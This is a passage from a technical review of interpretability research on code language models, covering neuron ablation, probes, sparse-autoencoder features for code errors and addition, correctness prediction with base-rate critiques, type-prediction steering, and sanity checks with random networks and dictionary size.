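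Constructs in Rust had fractions about two to three times as high, 0.215 in Qwen and 0.201 in DeepSeek. Broadly the same constructs had high fractions in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean the same order. Some constructs therefore seem to get more neurons of their own because of the language or the prediction task rather than an accident in one model.

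The models represented the constructs at different depths. Concept fractions were highest in about layers 17 to 19 of Qwen's 28 layers, and in layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek's 32. A researcher who searched only one layer of each model for Python syntax could easily find it in one model and miss it in the other.

The results depend on a high threshold for counting a neuron as active. Wilam counted a neuron as active if the size of its activation exceeded 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.1 the concept fractions were almost zero. At 0.5, every neuron that was active on one program for a construct was active on all the others for that construct. Wilam takes this as a sign that the neurons are stable detectors, but the programs may have been too similar, particularly at the last token, the only place the study recorded activity.

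#### What probes can show

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *AST-Probe*, an earlier probing method that Sharma and colleagues discuss, relates a model's internal representations to syntax trees. Wilam trained linear probes to distinguish real constructs from bare keywords. For 24 Python constructs, the probes were right between 97.6% and 99.7% of the time at every layer of Qwen.

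These scores show that the activations contain enough information to tell the two kinds of program apart, but not that the model represents loops. A probe could succeed by detecting whether "for" is inside a comment or string, which cells in the 2015 networks already tracked. Sharma and colleagues raise the related concern that probes can score highly on code without revealing any abstraction, because code is so regular. A harder test would compare constructs in similar surroundings, such as a `for` loop and a `while` loop that do the same thing.

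The very high score at the earliest layers also suggests that part of the task is easy. In Qwen, the neurons specific to constructs are most prominent in much later layers.

#### Does the model use these neurons?

Wilam also set the neurons specific to each construct to zero in Qwen and measured the effect on the model's predictions. If those neurons matter for the construct, zeroing them should lower the probability of the correct token more in programs that contain the construct than where only its keyword appears. It should also lower that probability more than zeroing the same number of random neurons does.

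Of the seven constructs with published results, `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert` passed clearly, while function definitions and `for` loops passed by small margins. `break` failed because removing random neurons had a greater effect than removing its own 362. DeepSeek has no clear peak layer to ablate, so this evidence covers only one model and one programming language.

The effects were small even where the test succeeded. For `import`, ablation lowered the log-probability of the correct token by 0.054 more in real imports than in the comparison programs, while the difference for random neurons was 0.007. If these are natural logarithms, 0.054 corresponds to a drop of about 5% in probability. The effects may be small because other neurons serve the same function, or because the method misses much of the representation. Wilam notes that ablation had no effect on constructs with few specific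 neurons, although probes could still detect those constructs.

Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in an earlier experiment, reported in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*. They hid tokens from models similar to BERT and found that hiding random tokens affected predictions more than hiding tokens from particular grammatical categories. They concluded that these models do not fully capture the structure of programs. But a model that had learned syntax well could produce the same result, because it can often predict a missing bracket from the surrounding code, while a missing variable name may be impossible to predict.

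#### A group that the parser does not name

Programmers use many concepts that do not appear in a syntax tree. One example is Rust's traits, which specify what a type can do, such as be copied or compared. When Wilam grouped the Rust keywords by the neurons specific to them in one layer of Qwen, nine formed a tight cluster: Enum, Send, Option, Iterator, Copy, Eq, Drop, Debug and ToString. Their average overlap was 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups of the same size. Wilam interprets the cluster as Rust's system of types and traits.

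That label fits only roughly. Seven of the nine are traits, but four other traits, Default, Display, Hash and Read, are in a different group with the keyword `trait`. The cluster is therefore fairly specific to traits but not very sensitive. The statistical test also probably overstates how unusual the group is, because the keywords to test together were chosen after seeing the clustering. No such group appeared in DeepSeek.

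### The same construct in different languages

If a model represents iteration itself, and not just the spelling of a Python loop, some of the neurons active on a Python loop should also be active on a Rust loop. Wilam compared seven pairs of constructs with similar roles in the two languages. The sharing fraction is the number of specific neurons the two constructs in a pair share, divided by the number in the smaller of their two sets and averaged over the layers.

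| Role | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 0.525 | 0.340 |
| Branching | 0.517 | 0.271 |
| Return | 0.503 | 0.177 |
| Type definition | 0.434 | 0.146 |
| Loop control | 0.330 | 0.289 |
| Module import | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| Function definition | 0.149 | 0.038 |

Wilam counts a pair as shared if the fraction is at least 0.1. By that standard, DeepSeek shares all seven and Qwen shares all but function definitions, which start with `def` in Python and `fn` in Rust.

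Shared keywords explain some of the pattern. Both languages use `for`, `if`, `return` and `break`, but their keywords for defining types, importing modules and defining functions differ. In DeepSeek, the average is 0.47 for the four roles with shared keywords and 0.28 for the other three. In Qwen, the averages are 0.27 and 0.10. Removing the neurons that respond to the bare keyword was meant to prevent this effect, but may not have eliminated it.

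Type definitions in DeepSeek are the best evidence for a representation that does not depend on spelling, because they share 0.434 of their neurons despite having no common keyword. Interpreting these numbers properly would also require the overlap between unrelated constructs, such as a loop in Python and an import in Rust.

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B translate programs between seven programming languages. They followed the process with the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to the activations at an intermediate layer to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there.

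In one example, CodeLlama translated a `for` loop from Java into Rust, where two dots mark a range of numbers. Its intermediate layers gave words such as "interval", "range" and "until" before the model predicted the Rust syntax. These words come from English or other programming languages and are not keywords in Java or Rust. This suggests that the model represents the idea of a range before it chooses how to write it, but the evidence is from a single loop.

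Across all the translations, English words and programming keywords became likely in the second half of the layers, before the correct output replaced them. Apart from the output language, C++ and C# contributed the most keywords. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that these two languages are closer to the model's internal concepts. A simpler explanation is that they have some of the longest keyword lists, so more of the intermediate words count as theirs.

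The researchers also compared the activations for 581 matching pieces of code. Just before the final layer, a piece of code was more similar to its translation than to any other code about 90% of the time. But the programs came from a website that keeps variable names, and usually comments, the same across languages, so a model could match many of them from the names alone. Giving the variables different names in each version would show how much of the similarity comes from the constructs.

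#### Neurons specific to one language

Some neurons respond mainly to one programming language. Kargaran and colleagues looked for such neurons across 11 languages, including HTML, although it is a markup language. They measured how often each neuron was active in each language, then chose those whose activity was most concentrated.

In Llama 3.1, setting the chosen neurons to zero mostly harmed predictions in the intended language. The difference was smaller for Java and C#, which the model represents much like other languages. In CodeLlama, the method found clearly separate neurons only for English. The researchers think CodeLlama's extensive additional training on code may have led it to share neurons among programming languages. Neurons exclusive to one language were mostly in the last few layers, where the model chooses the exact tokens to write.

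A model can represent `return` in more than one way. It may have a neuron like the one that Gurnee and colleagues found for Go, and others that respond to returning a value in several languages. Only the second kind would match the general concept that programmers have, but the Go neuron helps the model predict what follows `return`, which depends on the language.

### Where code features lie in a dictionary

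*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) examined whether code features point in similar directions, using an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

They first grouped features by how often they were active in the same text, ignoring the features' directions. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted how often each pair of features appeared in the same block. An algorithm then split the features into groups that tended to appear together. With two groups of roughly equal size, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English. With three, the code and mathematics group stayed mostly intact, while the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

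Li and colleagues then checked whether features in the same group, which they call a "lobe" by analogy with the brain, also had similar directions. A simple classifier could predict a feature's group from its direction alone, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. This rules out chance, but it does not mean that the groups are sharply separated, because with thousands of features even a modest tendency is easy to detect.

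One possible explanation is that the directions of many code features share a component that makes code more likely in general. This would resemble the overlap among the three base64 features in the one-layer model. It would be worth removing that component and checking what structure remains.

The lobes correspond to kinds of document, not to parts of a program. A feature for loops and a feature for comments can both be active in the same block of 256 tokens, so the method would group them together even if programmers would never confuse them. To test whether the dictionary is also organised by construct, one could count features as appearing together only when they are active on the same token, then compare the resulting groups with the parser's labels.

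## Do features capture what code does, or only how it looks?

The lines `return left + right` and `return left + rihgt` have the same syntax tree, a return statement that adds two identifiers. If the function's arguments are `left` and `right`, the first line works and the second crashes. A feature that responds to the crash has to use information that a parser doesn't record.

The best examples of features that capture what code does come from Claude 3 Sonnet, where one feature responds to errors in code and another to functions that add. Researchers examined these individual cases closely by hand. Later studies tested features for code correctness and bugs on hundreds of programs, and their results are much weaker than the headline numbers suggest.

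### A feature for errors in code

Templeton and colleagues started with a Python console session containing a function that was meant to add `left` and `right` but misspelled the second name as `rihgt`. Feature 1M/1013764, from the dictionary of about a million features, was active almost continuously on the misspelled name.

This could have been a feature for Python, for typing mistakes or for typing mistakes in code, so they tried other texts:

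| Text | Is the feature active? |
|---|---|
| `rihgt` in the same function written in C or Scheme | Yes |
| "turn rihgt" in walking directions in English | No |
| `1 / 0` | Yes |
| A call that asks for a message to be printed −1 times | Yes |

The feature was also active on array overflows, attempts to add a string to a number, writes to a null pointer, plainly false assertions such as `1==2`, and commands that exit with a nonzero code. A nonzero exit code is the normal way for a program to report failure, so the feature may respond to anything going wrong when code runs, not just to bugs.

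Some of the strongest examples also contain names like `thisFunctionCrashes` and `notAValidPythonModule`, which programmers used to label errors they caused on purpose. The English words in these names may explain part of the activity, but not all of it, since `1 / 0` contains no words.

#### Steering the error feature

Templeton and colleagues then forced the feature to extreme values in three console sessions. When the code was correct and the feature was set to three times its maximum, the model wrote an error message instead of the answer. According to the message, Python cannot add two integers, which is false.

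With the feature set to −5 times its maximum, the model predicted that the misspelled code would output 3, as if the function worked. When the researchers added another `>>>`, the console's prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling. They caution that this rewriting depends on the details of the prompt.

The first two results would also fit a feature that means "an error message comes next". Faulty code and error messages appear together in a console, so the activations alone can hardly distinguish a feature for one from a feature for the other. The rewritten function is harder to explain this way, because the model changed the code as well as the output. Repeating the steering outside a console would help, for example by asking the model whether a function in a file contains a mistake.

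Nobody has reported how many errors the feature misses. Templeton and colleagues did not establish that it covers all errors, and they suspect that many other features represent different kinds. Most of their examples are errors that make a program crash or visibly fail. Many real bugs do neither. For example, a loop that stops one item too early can return a plausible wrong answer. Testing the feature on programs with known bugs of both kinds would show which ones it responds to.

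### A feature for addition

Another feature in the same dictionary, 1M/697189, is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on `bar` when the code defines `bar` to return `x + y`, but not when `bar` returns `x * y`. The name is the same in both cases, so its spelling cannot explain the difference.

In a further test, `foo` added its arguments, `goo` multiplied them, and `bar` only called one of the other two. The feature was active on `bar` when it called `foo` and inactive when it called `goo`, even though the definition of `foo` was still a few lines above, so a plus sign somewhere in the program isn't enough to activate it. To distinguish the two cases, the model has to connect `bar` to the function it calls, and that function to its operation.

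The addition feature also affects the model's answers. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model to run code with an adding function, this feature was among the ten with the highest attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the output. The model normally answered 2 when asked for the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. When they set the addition feature to five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and wrote that the function returns the sum of its arguments.

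This is probably the clearest case of a feature that follows what code does. Still, the published examples all write addition as `x + y`, so the feature could represent the use of the plus operator rather than addition. It would help to test the feature on `x - (-y)`, which adds two numbers without a plus sign, and on the Python expression `"ab" + "cd"`, which uses a plus sign to join two strings. A function that adds by counting upwards in a loop would also be a useful test.

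### The problem with naming features by their strongest examples

The labels "code error" and "addition" are based mainly on texts where the features are clearly active. A common objection is that such texts are unusual. Most features are weakly active much more often than strongly active, and the weak cases may have little to do with the label.

Suppose a feature reaches full strength on one token in a million and a tenth of full strength on a hundred tokens in a million. The weak activations then add up to ten times the strong one. If later layers use the weak activations for something else, the label describes only a small part of what the feature does. Steering at several times the maximum activation won't reveal this, because it tests only the effect of strong activations.

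Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their features become less specific at low activations, but argue that the largest activations influence behaviour most and that setting the weak ones to zero often doesn't make the SAE's reconstruction much worse. They also suggest harmless explanations, such as that a weak activation represents low confidence or a related idea. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, seems to activate weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

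The reply is convincing for any single token, where a weak activation has little effect, but less so for the total effect over a whole text. A small change in reconstruction error can also still matter for predictions.

The evidence needed to settle this for the two code features is missing, because the researchers published specificity ratings at each activation level only for four other features. Specificity is easier to check for code than for most topics, because one can run the program. If the error feature is often weakly active on programs that work, its label is too narrow.

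### Predicting whether a model's code will work

A study of a smaller model provides numbers that the Sonnet examples lack. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for correctness features in Gemma 2 2B. They used about 1,000 short programming problems from the Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP) collection. Each prompt contained a problem description, three test cases and the line "# Solution:". An answer counted as correct only if it passed all three tests.

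They recorded the Gemma Scope features on the prompt's last token in all 26 layers and discarded those active on more than 2% of a general text sample. Using half of the problems, they selected the two features whose average strength, when active, differed most clearly between problems the model solved and problems it failed. One was stronger before failures and the other before successes. They then tested both features on other problems.

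#### The scores compared with a constant guess

The "incorrect" feature had an F1 score of 0.821 and the "correct" feature 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents faulty code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. They suggest using the "incorrect" feature to alert developers to faulty code.

These scores depend heavily on how often the model fails. Gemma 2 2B solved only 29.9% of the problems, so someone who always answers "incorrect" is right 70.1% of the time and never misses a failure. If the test problems had the same failure rate, the constant guesses score as follows:

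| Prediction | Specificity | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" feature | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Always "incorrect" | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
| "Correct" feature | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Always "correct" | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |

The "incorrect" feature does no better than the constant guess, and the "correct" feature does slightly better than its own constant guess. The reported asymmetry therefore comes from the failure rate and provides little evidence about how the model represents code.

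AUROC, which doesn't depend on the failure rate, supports the same conclusion. For the "incorrect" feature, it is the probability that the feature is more active on a randomly chosen failed problem than on a randomly chosen solved one. For the "correct" feature, solved and failed are swapped. AUROC is about 0.6 for both features, where 0.5 is chance, so each contains a little information about the outcome.

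The alarm would also be of little use at the chosen threshold. Out of 1,000 problems, the feature would flag about 982, including roughly 292 of the 299 that the model solves.

The failure rate can also explain why the F1 score of the "incorrect" feature rose from 0.821 to 0.986 when the researchers raised the temperature, which makes the model choose its tokens more randomly. They take the rise as a sign that anomalies stay detectable, but they read the feature's activation before the model chooses any token, so the temperature can't affect it. Only the share of failures can change, and if about 97% of answers fail, a classifier that always predicts "incorrect" scores 0.986.

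#### A forecast made before the code exists

Both features are measured on the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so neither can be detecting an error in the answer. At most, they reflect how hard the problem is for the model or what kind of answer it is about to write.

Tahimic and Cheng say the "correct" feature responds to formatting, so it also activates on tidy but faulty code. This may be true for code elsewhere, but it can't explain the scores, because the only code in the prompt is in the test cases. They infer what the "incorrect" feature detects from its logit weights, which favour "None" and similar tokens. But logit weights show which tokens a feature promotes, not what activates it.

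*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) also finds information about success at this position, using a linear probe trained on the last prompt token alone. The model has not written any code at that point, so the probe shows that the model's activations contain a forecast of success, much as a person can often tell from a question whether they will get it right. Such a forecast is different from recognising that a finished program is wrong.

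### Steering and removing the correctness features

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose another pair of features. They compared how often each feature was active before successes and before failures, and took the features with the largest difference in each direction. Adding the "correct" steering feature fixed 4.04% of the answers that had been wrong but broke 14.66% of those that had been right. On 1,000 problems, it would fix about 28 answers and break about 44, lowering the pass rate from 29.9% to about 28.3%.

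They propose steering only when the other feature predicts a mistake. With the current feature, this would be almost the same as always steering, because it flags nearly every problem.

Some of the repairs change what the code does. In one example, a function meant to count how often each character appears originally returned zero for every character. After steering, the function contained a working loop. Yet the tokens this feature promotes most are spaces, tabs and comment symbols.

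The "incorrect" steering feature mostly promotes versions of the token "eight", and steering with it strongly enough to have an effect made the model repeat the digit 8. The researchers selected the feature because it was active more often before failures, but it has little to do with mistakes.

#### What removal shows

The most dramatic result comes from removing the "correct" steering direction. For this, the researchers changed every weight matrix that contributes to the activations passed between layers:

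$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W\mathbf{d}^{T}\mathbf{d}$$

Here **d** is the feature's direction, written as a unit row vector. The subtraction removes the part of each matrix's output along **d**, so the model can no longer write in that direction. Afterwards, 83.6% of the previously correct answers were wrong, compared with 19.0% after removing a control feature that didn't distinguish successes from failures.

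The direction clearly matters, but perhaps for starting to write Python rather than for writing it correctly. Without it, the model produced comments or nothing at all instead of faulty programs. The feature's preference for spaces and tabs also fits this explanation. The comparison with the control doesn't rule it out, because the control came from layer 1 and the feature from layer 16. A fairer control would be another layer 16 feature that is often active when the model begins to write code.

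Tahimic and Cheng also found that steering with the "correct" feature moved attention towards the test cases by 14.6 percentage points. They infer that successful code depends on attending to tests rather than to the description. However, the tests also contain the function's name and show its arguments, and the model needs both even to write a wrong answer.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) adopts the study's original reading, that a direction is causally necessary for correct code, and that some directions predict errors but none predict correctness. The removal result supports only the weaker claim that the direction is necessary for producing code, and the base rate undermines the reported difference between predicting errors and predicting correctness.

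### Is there a general signal for correct code?

A model's representation of correctness should be more likely to appear in activations read after the code is complete. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They used directions calculated from labelled programs, rather than SAE features.

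One way to calculate such a direction is to subtract the average activations on incorrect programs from the average on correct ones. A program's score is how far its activations extend along that direction. The researchers gave each model four candidate programs for a problem, only one of them correct, and checked whether the correct one had the highest score, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

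On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that use external libraries, the best method chose correctly in 71% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, when its directions came from other BigCodeBench problems. When the directions came from a version of MBPP, the score on BigCodeBench was 36% for Mistral and 41% for CodeLlama and OpenCoder. When they came from simple tasks written by a language model, the four models scored between 16% and 28%, which is about the level of guessing.

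Other settings transferred better, reaching at most 60% on BigCodeBench. Directions from MBPP worked fairly well on HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, and reached 79% for Qwen. MBPP and HumanEval problems are much alike, so the signal seems to transfer between similar tasks but not reliably to different ones.

#### Pairs that differ only in the bug

Style may be one reason the directions transfer poorly. The correct programs used to calculate them were reference solutions, while the incorrect ones were a model's failed attempts. In one pair, the correct program is a single line and the incorrect one is a loop with an accumulator, so a direction could separate them by style alone.

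Ribeiro and colleagues introduced single bugs into correct programs, for example by changing `a + b` to `a - b` or `x = 5` to `x = 6`. They kept only the changes that made a program fail its tests, which left about 28,000 for BigCodeBench and 4,600 for HumanEval. In some versions, another model rewrote the faulty program without changing its behaviour, so that it would also differ from the correct one in style.

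On BigCodeBench, a direction calculated from these pairs separated similar pairs very accurately but didn't help choose among the ordinary candidates, so isolating the bug didn't reveal a general signal for correctness. The earlier directions may have relied on style. Artificial bugs may also be easy to notice, because a changed operator often makes a line look odd, while a model's own mistakes tend to look natural.

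Even if a direction transferred well, it would remain unclear whether the model can use it and what it tracks. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that the rest of the model may be unable to use an answer that an outside classifier can recover from the activations. A signal may also track the model's confidence in its judgement instead of the quality of the program. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) separates confidence from program quality by training one probe to predict whether a program is correct and another to predict whether the model's verdict on it is correct.

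### Finding bugs and vulnerabilities

In bug detection, the task is to judge whether existing code is faulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) ran buggy and repaired versions of Java functions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B and recorded the SAE features in every layer. They fed the features that differed most between the two versions into a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

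They compared the results with classifiers based on word counts and with three language models further trained for the task, one version of GraphCodeBERT and two of ModernBERT. The best SAE result was above these baselines on all three data sets:

| Data set | Pairs | Best F1 | Source of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Bug Java | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
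| HumanEval in Java | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

Half of the functions contain a bug, so always answering "buggy" gives an F1 score of 0.67. The HumanEval result is no better than that, and the trained baselines did worse. The highest score comes from the smallest data set. Its test set, a fifth of the functions, has only about 36, so four mistakes would give a score of about 0.89 and six would give 0.83.

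Defects4J is larger, and 0.76 is clearly above the constant guess, but the classifier may be detecting a side effect of repairs rather than the bugs themselves. Repairs often add a check or a special case, so the fixed version may be longer or contain more `if` statements. Melo and colleagues warn that such surface patterns may explain their results. They also had no baseline that used the models' raw activations, so the study can't show that the SAE helped.

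Their examples of individual features have the same weakness. In one, a faulty function adds a slash to the end of a database address even when no database name follows. A GPT-2 feature is more active where the function joins pieces of the address, and the researchers interpret this as locating the bug. But the repaired function joins the same pieces in a different place, so a feature for joining strings would be active in both.

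#### Security vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can exploit, and it often looks like ordinary working code. Templeton and colleagues report features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond both to vulnerable code and to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the features generalise across surface forms, since a paragraph about security and unsafe C code have little text in common.

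A feature that responds to discussion of vulnerabilities can be a poor detector of unsafe code, because it may also be active on a comment saying that a programmer has just fixed a vulnerability. One could test for this by comparing the feature's activity on unsafe code without comments and on safe code whose comments mention security.

Some recent work has moved from SAE features to other parts of the model. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) uses attention heads to locate one direction for security and another for correctness, then adds both while the model writes. It describes its target as vulnerabilities that share no surface tokens. Finding the two directions separately makes sense, because a program can pass all its tests and still be unsafe.

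### Inferring types from names or from use

Type prediction is another way to separate how code looks from what it does. A variable's type is the kind of value it holds, such as a number or a piece of text. In Python and TypeScript, programmers can leave types out. A model can infer a missing type from how the code uses the variable, or guess it from the name, for instance that `n` is a whole number.

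In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) studied this question in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of StarCoderBase. They took real programs, hid one type and kept the cases that the model predicted correctly. They then renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other type annotations until the prediction was wrong. None of these edits changes what the program does. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to make the model predict `Repository` instead of `dict`.

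Errors like this suggest that the model relies on names. To find out whether it could still infer the type, the researchers calculated a steering vector for each layer ℓ:

$$\mathbf{t}_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x^+,\,x^-)\in D}\big(A_\ell(x^+) - A_\ell(x^-)\big)$$

*D* is the set of program pairs, *x*⁺ is the original program, *x*⁻ is the edited one, and *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation on the last token before the prediction. The vector is thus the average difference between activations that lead to a correct prediction and those that lead to a wrong one. They added it in five neighbouring layers to edited programs from a separate test set, all of which the model got wrong without steering. For Python, steering corrected the following shares:

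| Edit | 1B, steered | 1B, random vector | 7B, steered | 7B, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 84% | 7% |
| Remove annotations | 48% | 20% | 49% | 11% |
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 36% | 16% | 50% | 10% |

The vector is unlikely to contain the answer, because it is an average over many types and no type could appear more than 25 times in the data. It more likely helps the model use information in the program. Steering was also about as accurate as training the smaller model further on programs with renamed types.

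The vectors partly transfer between languages. In the smaller model, a vector from TypeScript corrected 85% of the Python programs with renamed types, close to the 90% for a vector from Python. For programs with all three edits, the TypeScript vector corrected 27% and the Python vector 36%. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a general mechanism for predicting types, and that the edits keep the model from recognising that it should use this mechanism.

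The differences between the edits make this conclusion less certain. Renaming types leaves the variable names in place, so a model that guesses types from names can still do so once steering has restored its usual behaviour. Renaming variables removes those names, so the model has to rely on how the code uses the value. Steering helps least with this edit. In the smaller model, it corrected only 7 percentage points more Python programs than a random vector did, and 3 points more TypeScript programs.

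A stricter test would use programs where a variable's name suggests one type and its use shows another, such as a variable called `count` that holds text. If steering led the model to predict a text type, the vector would be activating a mechanism that follows what the code does, whereas a prediction of a number type would mean the vector was only restoring the model's reliance on variable names.

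## Are these features in the model, or made by the method and the data?

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of features from any activations, even those of a network with random weights. The dictionary depends on the language model, but also on the text run through it, the dictionary's size, the sparsity setting and the random starting values for training. A feature for code may therefore reflect something the model learned, or only that brackets and semicolons are common in code. It may be narrow because the model represents a narrow distinction, or because the dictionary was large enough to include one. A second sparse autoencoder trained on the same model may not contain the feature.

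Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are composed of features or features are only a convenient description. Later experiments show that features can look meaningful for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned.

### Features from untrained networks

If features reflected only the text, an SAE should find the same kinds of feature in a network that has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix of their one-layer model, which destroyed their learned arrangement, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others were active in recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, but only on a seemingly arbitrary subset of the tokens, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. They concluded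 that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

Even in a model with random weights, we would expect to find features for one symbol and features that are active on some of the tokens in code. Each token enters the network as its own fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, so different tokens produce different activations. A random attention block also mixes in information from earlier tokens, and code contains different tokens from prose, which is probably enough for a crude response to code. Either kind of feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything.

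In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on both versions. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the label to judge which texts were marked correctly.

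In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The scores fell to roughly chance only in a control that gave a token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

This fits fairly well with the 2023 result, despite seeming to contradict it. The score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity, and "the word 'file'" is a very easy label to apply. The shuffled one-layer model also had many features like that. Model size matters too, since the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest Pythia models.

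#### What separates trained from random

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *v* in its strongest examples. With base-2 logarithms, a feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so later features depended less on any particular token. In the random networks, it tended to stay low. But a feature active on unrelated tokens also has high entropy, and the control with fresh random embeddings had high entropy at every layer, so entropy doesn't measure abstraction.

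Agreement between SAEs separates trained from random networks more clearly. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs from different random starting points on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the trained model's features reappeared in almost every SAE, but few of the random network's features did, even though their labels could still score highly.

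If a feature's effect on the output matches its activity, that is further evidence that the feature is in the model. A feature in a random network could be active on base64, but there is no reason to expect it to raise the scores of further base64 tokens. Features that depend on relations within a program are also hard to explain by the text alone. One example is the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the embedding of a function's name contains no information about what the function does.

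#### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they froze the features' directions at their random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder weights at theirs. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

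These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model's output.

The result is a serious problem for the scores, but it doesn't show that the model lacks features. Every version still learned something from a trained model's activations. The limit of 0.8 also leaves considerable room for learning. A unit direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**, where **r** is the random start and **u** is any perpendicular unit direction that training selects. Training can therefore determine more than a third of the direction's squared length (0.6² = 0.36).

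### Dictionary size and feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that feature splitting occurs because the model has some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broad feature, and a larger one would separate its members.

The conjecture explains why the smaller dictionaries contained many features active on every instance of one token, such as the " P" that begins "Pattern". These features were odd because the model can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without using neurons. In larger dictionaries, the single " P" feature split into many, each active in a different context and with different effects on the output. A small dictionary can therefore make a group of context-dependent features look like a single feature that detects spelling.

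Splitting also makes the predictions more specific. In the smallest dictionary, the feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes general mathematical words. In a larger dictionary, the feature for "the" in machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". However, some features split and others merge from one dictionary to the next, so they don't form a neat tree.

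#### Is there a final list?

If the conjecture is right, larger dictionaries should approach a definitive list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call features canonical if they form a unique, complete list and none of them can be divided further. They looked for such a list mainly in GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

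To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the feature duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these tended to improve the reconstruction, so small dictionaries miss some things entirely, as well as combining others.

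Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features from smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary, although it contains no new information.

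To see how common this is, the researchers trained a second SAE, with 2,304 components, on the directions of 49,152 features. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, German and words that start with E, among others. The direction for rugby included components for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. So a feature with a clear human label can contain a component for spelling.

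Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the components explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions. So the larger features can often be divided, but much of what they represent may not be a combination of simpler parts.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. On this view, the number of base64 features depends partly on the size the researcher chooses, and no single count is correct. But their evidence comes from two fairly small models and doesn't cover dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

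### Absorption and the sparsity setting

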